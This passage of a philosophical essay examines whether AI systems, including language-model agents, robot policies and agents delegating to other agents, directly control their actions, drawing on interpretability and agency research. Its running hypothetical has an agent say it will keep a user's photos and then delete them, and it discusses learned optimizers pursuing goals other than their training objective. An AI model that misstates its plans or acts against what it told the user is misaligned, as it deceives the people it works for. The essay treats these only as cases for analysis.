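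All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The results show that some networks form such states and others don't, and they give no reason to think that larger networks can't form them.

### Planned moves

The clearest examples of states that represent something as to be done may come from networks that play games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a network called DRC that learned the game from rewards, without being given a procedure for planning.

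Using probes, the researchers found that the network represented the long-term effects of its moves. They then changed these representations and confirmed that the plans influenced what the network did. The network formed plans in a way that resembled searching forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal at the same time. The plans appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving.

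The plans in DRC therefore cause its moves and don't just correlate with them. They may not be immediate causes, because changing a plan and seeing a different move doesn't show what happens in between. But they have an advantage over the rabbit feature. Hanna and Ameisen, like Lindsey and colleagues, found that features for planned words seem to represent those words whether or not the model is planning to say them, so the same feature might be active when a model is reading about rabbits. If the feature represents "rabbit" as a word to be said, that is only because of its role in the network at that moment.

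Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in Qwen-3 that look more like instructions, because they push towards a particular word before the model reaches it, such as "night" in "in the night". When they added such features to models continuing children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. The effect depended on how strongly they added the feature, and few couplets involved features of this kind.

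### How near must the cause be?

These experiments did not test Mele's condition, so applying it to their results is a philosophical extension.

We can list every step between a network's activations and its output, whereas we don't know everything that happens in a brain between an intention and the first motor signal. Activations in one layer of the network produce activations in the next, and the last layer's activations give the probabilities from which the random procedure picks a token. If an immediate cause has to be the last one, only that final stage qualifies. But a network goes through the final stage for every token it produces, including spelling mistakes and the commas in a list. The final stage contains a score for each possible next token, and it represents deleting the photos as something to be done only in so far as the first token of the command scores highly.

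Motor representations raised the same problem for the proximality condition. A defender of the condition can again reply that the action starts inside the system, or she can allow intermediate steps as long as none of them is a further controlling state. On the second reading, whether the features for "accountant" meet the condition depends on whether the features for "an" are controlling states or merely part of how the network produces a word. The experiment does not show which description is right.

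The widened condition is easier to satisfy because it allows any controlling state of the agent to be the immediate cause. The features for "an" could be the immediate cause even if they are too simple to be an intention, but they would still have to be states of the agent.

### Whose state is it?

Shepherd admits that his third requirement is "shifty", because it relies on an intuitive distinction between states of a person and states of her parts. Intuition is little help in drawing that distinction for a network. A feature for "an" seems more like processing in someone's visual system, and the plan to delete the photos seems more like an intention, but perhaps only because we can put the plan into words.

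List gives a partial answer by locating agency in the AI system as a whole, not in the computer that runs it. A state would then belong to the agent if we need it to explain what the whole system does and why. The "rabbit" feature may qualify, because it explains both the last word and the words leading up to it. The five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B look more like nerves, because they explain how information about the rhyme gets from one place to another.

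We could also ask how widely a state is available within the system. A person's intention affects more than one movement. If she intends to delete some photos, she can usually say so, she will check that she has copies, and she will stop if she learns that they aren't duplicates. An activation that only raised the probability of a delete command would have none of these effects. The written plan may be more widely available, because later steps can all draw on it. The agent could use it to answer a question from the user or to reorder its tasks.

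An agent's stated plan can differ from the internal state that causes its action. Suppose the agent writes "I'll keep the holiday photos" and then deletes them, and researchers find an activation that represented deleting them and caused the command. If the written sentence had no effect on the command, it was not the intention the agent acted on, however clearly it stated a plan. But the activation may not be that intention either. If it also shaped which folders the agent checked and what it told the user afterwards, it would be natural to say that the agent meant to delete the photos and wrote something misleading. If it only triggered the command, the deletion would look more like a slip, even if no other state came between the activation and the output.

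## When one system trains or instructs another, which of them directly controls the action?

Even if researchers show that an activation in the photo-deleting agent was its intention to delete the photos, and that it caused the command, someone might still doubt that the agent controlled the deletion. Training gave the agent the weights that produce such activations, and another program may have assigned it the task. If an engineer or a second agent intended the deletion first, the photo-deleting agent may be only the means by which someone else exercised control.

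### Shaping a policy and computing behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights for a network. The trained network may also qualify if it compares plans before it acts. The training process is then called the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from what they say is the Greek for "below". The base objective is the score that guides training, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses in its own search.

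Useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching for a design that worked.

A mesa-optimizer is a network whose computation includes a search. Hubinger and colleagues warn against taking the term to mean a small agent inside the network with plans of its own. They also generally treat the base optimizer as an ordinary algorithm, not an intelligent agent that chooses to create another. Training a network therefore doesn't normally involve two agents, unlike Peacocke's case of the patient and the neurophysiologist.

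A network can learn to pursue something other than the base objective, as the CoinRun agent did when it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The base objective explains why a network has its weights, but those weights and the current input determine what it does. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced brains that let people choose not to have children.

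If training continues while a robot works, the objective continues to influence the robot, but only its later behaviour. The reward for one attempt to lift a cup may change the weights before the next attempt, but it comes too late to guide the hand during the first.

### Controllers that do not search

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objects that this definition of an optimizer leaves out many systems that steer events effectively. A selection process, such as gradient descent, can try an option, score it and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. The missile reads its sensors and corrects its course, but it can't fly the route again to test whether another turn would have been better. It may do this with fixed formulas and no search.

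A chess program both selects and controls, since it searches through possible moves to play a single game well. A thermostat or a plant only controls, and a plant has no apparent internal representation of a target. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, not two kinds of system, but admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction.

The objection matters because many learned policies may work like the missile. A robot arm's policy could turn each camera image straight into a motor command without comparing alternatives. It would not be a mesa-optimizer, but it might still control the arm directly, just as a person can catch a ball without considering several ways to catch it. Searching doesn't guarantee direct control either. A chess program that prints its moves for a person to make controls the pieces only through that person.

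Demski's notion of control is also broader than the one philosophers of action use. Demski judges a controller by how well it does its job, whereas the philosophers' notion requires a controlling state that represents something as to be done. A plant can reliably turn towards the light without such a state.

### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A system can meet this definition without searching. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

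Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, the square where it ends up, and its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

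If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that knows this goes right. The experimenter then changes the other mechanisms, giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

1. She changes the ice so that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 25 per cent of the time. Choosing left now gives it a 0.70 chance, and it switches to left.
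2. She restores the ice and puts the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time. Left is again better, and the mouse again switches.
3. She makes the mouse's chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up. It no longer adapts to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means.
4. She makes its choice irrelevant to where it ends up. It now stops adapting even to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

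Kenton and colleagues conclude that the choice is a decision whose goal is to get the cheese. They prove that their procedure gives the correct labels under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best rule available and can learn about the changes.

A finished policy often fails this test. If a heater started to cool the room instead of warming it, the thermostat would carry on as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a policy, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the learned policy, because its weights no longer change.

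Where a system gets its purpose is a separate question from what moves it now. A clockmaker gives a clock its purpose, but the clock's own spring turns the hands. Similarly, a learned algorithm can get its purpose from another system and still be what "directly takes actions", as Hubinger and colleagues say it does.

Which variables count as decisions also depends on which ones the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a model containing a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. The procedure labels the blueprint as a decision, but if we leave the blueprint out, it labels the thermometer as one instead. The same would happen with Frankfurt's spider. Suppose the boy who pulls the strings always moves the spider towards food. If we leave his hand out of the model, the spider's movement adapts whenever the food moves, so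 it looks like the spider's decision.

### What later work changed

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score that also applies to a finished policy. For each level of success that a system pursuing a given goal could have, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system actually does. The score is how much better this prediction is than chance.

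Suppose there is no ice, and a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to its two options. Using natural logarithms, this prediction's average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a 50/50 prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 if the mouse always went to the cheese and 0 if it moved at random. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69, because its behaviour is equally far from random.

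The measure can be applied without specifying which variables are mechanisms, and it allows a policy with frozen weights to be goal-directed. But because it depends only on behaviour, it can't be used to determine who is in control. If someone pulled the mouse to the cheese with a string every time, the mouse would still score 0.69.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point about the choice of variables. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on choices they call arbitrary: where we draw its boundary, which variables we use to find the source of its actions, which goals we count as meaningful and what we count as adapting. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They ask, for example, whether a mouse that runs to some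 cheese wants this piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry.

These arguments are persuasive about agency in general, but we have less freedom in choosing a model when the question is direct control. To determine whether the boy or the spider controls the spider's legs, we need a model that covers every candidate, including the boy's hand. Whether the legs would have moved without the boy then doesn't depend on perspective, though we may still disagree about whether two parts make up one agent.

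### Three ways to stand behind another system

The table covers three cases, in which an engineer trains a robot arm to lift cups, a planner sets tasks for a robot's movements, and a language-model agent hands a job to another. For each candidate for direct control, it applies four conditions that philosophers developed for people: the widened proximality condition, Mele's condition on directness (labelled "non-derivation"), Bishop's sensitivity condition, and Peacocke's ban on routes that run through another agent's intentions (labelled "second agent"). This assumes that the learned systems have controlling states, which researchers would have to establish by experiments like those on planned words and moves.

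| Candidate | Proximality | Non-derivation | Sensitivity | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trained the arm | Not met | Not met | Met only until training ends | Met, unless the policy is an agent |
| The arm's trained policy | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Robot's planner, taken alone | Not met | Not met | Met for the choice of task | Met, unless the low-level policy is an agent |
| The whole robot | Met | Met | Met | Met |
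| Agent that delegates | Not met | Not met | Usually met | Not met |
| Agent that receives the job | Met | Met | Met | Met |

### The engineer and the trained arm

The sensitivity condition best supports the claim that the engineer is in control. If she had wanted the arm to stack cups, she would have chosen a different reward, and training would have produced a different policy. But if she changes her mind the day after training ends, the arm will go on lifting cups until she retrains it. Whether the arm's action is sensitive to her intention therefore depends on when we imagine her intention being different. She is in much the same position as the Frenchman who trained himself to look right before crossing the road.

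The engineer may meet the second-agent condition if the finished policy isn't an agent, as Kenton and colleagues would generally say, because then no second agent comes between her and the arm. But her control can still be indirect. A man who sets an alarm clock also relies on no second agent, yet he controls the ringing only by controlling the clock. If we treat the policy as an agent on the basis of MacDermott's measure, the engineer fails this condition too. On either view, her control is indirect because she controls the arm through training, or through a stop button if she has one.

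Although the engineer doesn't directly control the arm, the policy may not either. If the policy had no controlling state, it would move the arm the way a spring turns the hands of a clock, and nobody would directly control the arm.

### The planner and the robot's hand

*$\tau_0$-VLA* (2026) describes a robot system in which a high-level learned policy determines what the robot does next and a low-level learned policy determines how. "VLA" stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. If the instruction is to clear a table, the high-level policy might generate the subtask "pick up the plate". The low-level policy uses this text, the current camera images and information about the robot's own body to output the next short series of movements. The high-level policy then generates a subtask again, and if the subtask has changed,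 the low-level policy switches to the new one.

If we treat the planner as a separate system, its action is producing text. It controls the hand only through that text, and the nearest cause of the movement is a state of the low-level policy. The planner therefore fails both the proximality and non-derivation conditions. If we instead treat the whole robot as the agent, "pick up the plate" is one of the robot's own states, like a woman's intention to pick up a particular pen, and the low-level policy plays the same role as her motor representation. The robot doesn't use its low-level policy as a means, just as she doesn't use her motor representation as one. Both conditions are then met, even though the machine is the same in both cases.

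Kenton and colleagues similarly describe two ways to model an actor-critic system, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how much reward each will bring. The detailed model contains two agents, and the coarser one contains a single agent. They regard both models as accurate.

How engineers divide a system into parts does little to settle which part directly controls the action. According to *Physical AI* (2026), Hi Robot passes language instructions to a separate low-level policy, while π0.5 generates both the subtask and the movements in a single model. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes two levels that share most of a network and learn together. Nor do the levels have to communicate in words. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) notes that in a system called Helix, the slower model passes a set of numbers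 to a policy that runs 200 times a second. A planner doesn't gain or lose control by using numbers instead of text, although text makes it easier to imagine one agent talking to another.

A more useful question, as with habits and motor representations, is whether the later state has the same goal as the earlier one and whether the earlier one can still change or stop it. The low-level policy in *τ₀-VLA* gets its task from the planner and has no competing task, which supports treating the robot as one agent. *DSWAM* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the planner receives five recent camera frames every two seconds and the hand may already have closed on the wrong plate by the time the planner issues a new instruction. People can usually redirect a reach much faster. The system can also run without the planner, in which case the part that moves the robot works directly from the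 user's instruction.

The low-level policy does much of the steering. *Physical AI* reports that HiRT, a system in which a slow model guides a fast one, raised success on dynamic tasks from 48 to 75 per cent, with comparable success on static ones. This is some evidence that fast corrections matter when things move, and a planner can't make them itself. A follower of Frankfurt would therefore look for guidance in both levels together. The question of which level is in control doesn't arise for every robot, because general-purpose models can now issue robot actions directly, though *An Unexpected Robot Policy* describes their reliability as uneven.

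### One language-model agent instructs another

Suppose the agent that wants to free up space writes to a second language-model agent, "Delete the duplicates in the holiday folder," instead of running the delete command itself. The second agent opens the folder, works out which files are duplicates and produces the command.

The first agent passes only the sensitivity test, because if it had asked the second agent to delete the blurred photos, the second would normally have deleted those. The first agent fails the non-derivation test because it wrote its message to get the photos deleted, and so, unlike Peacocke's patient, used the other agent as a means.

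We also have a better reason to count the second agent as an agent than we had for the cup-lifting arm. Kenton and colleagues observe that we can easily tell people about changes in what their actions will do. We could also tell a language model that the delete command in a particular folder only moves files to an archive, and it might choose another command at once, even though its weights are frozen. We therefore shouldn't extend the verdict on finished policies to language models without trying this experiment.

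Two agents that run copies of the same network have similar abilities and habits, but they don't share an intention, so when one instructs the other, it is not a single agent delegating to itself. The second copy has only the message, and none of the activations that led the first copy to write it. If the first copy changes its plan afterwards, the second will carry on until it receives another message.

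A shared goal doesn't make two systems one agent, although the procedure in *Discovering Agents* can treat them as one. When Kenton and colleagues apply it to a person and a robot who both act to satisfy the person's preferences, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and suggest that differences in what the person and the robot know and remember might help to separate them.

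Suppose instead that the first agent writes the exact command and the second can only approve or refuse it. The second agent then resembles Bishop's assistant, who can block a movement but can't select one. If the second agent approves, it is natural to say that the first deleted the photos, and a second-agent condition that ruled this out would be too strict. In the original example, the second agent can select, because it chooses which files count as duplicates. It directly controls which command runs, while the first agent indirectly controls which folder loses files.

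When one agent instructs another, the second keeps direct control of its action. The instruction reaches it through its ordinary way of taking in information, much as news of a football result reaches Plum. If the first agent could alter the second's activations, as researchers do to change a model's planned rhyme, it would be more like the neuroscientists who bypass Plum's capacity to respond to news.

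Delegation becomes harder to analyse when the agents ask each other questions and revise the plan together. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is very hard to measure even for two mice responding to each other, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Direct control is easier to assign in such cases. We may know which agent produced the command to delete a photo even if we can't work out whose idea it was.

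### Does control have to be learned?

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that no system can be an agent without having learned. Agency requires control, control requires that the mechanism behind an action belong to the agent, and Räz claims that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent only through learning. If this is right, a policy gains control of its own through training.

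Räz tests the idea on a simple program that plays a blocking game. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves that way, and the program must move the same way to block it. At first the program chooses at random. Each successful block makes the same response to that arrow more likely, and after many rounds the program nearly always succeeds. Räz says that its early moves aren't actions, because they result from chance and the probabilities the designers set, but that its later moves are actions in a very rudimentary sense, because the program acquired the new probabilities through its own experience.

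A second program has the correct responses built in and plays perfectly from the start, but Räz denies that it has any control. After 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning. In one version of the learning program, the success rate falls from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent and then recovers, while the second program fails every time from then on. This is good evidence that learning helps in a changing world, but it doesn't show that the second program lacked control before the reversal, just as knowing only one piece doesn't show that a pianist lacks control when she plays it.

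Räz also considers a program that repeats a response if it earned a reward and otherwise tries the other one. This program copes with the reversal, but Räz denies that it is a candidate agent, because its designers fixed in advance how it would respond to every possible history. The contrast with the learning program is doubtful, because designers also chose that program's rule for updating its probabilities, and we could describe the simpler program as changing its own probabilities from 1 to 0 after a failure. Räz acknowledges that the choice of learning rule limits the learning program's independence and considers more flexible versions, but the difference then looks like one of degree.

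Copying raises a further difficulty. Suppose an engineer loads the arm's trained weights into a second arm, which has never moved before. It lifts cups as well as the first and responds to the same changes in its surroundings. Räz could say that the copy inherits the first arm's history. But if a faulty machine accidentally wrote the same numbers into a third arm, that arm would have no history of learning to inherit, yet it would succeed and fail in the same circumstances as the others. Its success in lifting each cup would not be luck, even though it gained the ability through a very unlikely accident.

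Räz could reply that history determines whose mechanism it is, not how well the mechanism works. Ownership needs some explanation, since Shepherd's requirement that a controlling state belong to the agent relies on intuition. Learning may often be part of that explanation, because a system that has adjusted a response through its own successes and failures has a better claim to that response than one that carries out a stored list. But requiring learning in every case seems too strong. A newborn animal turns its head towards its mother's milk without having learned to, and no one else is controlling the movement.
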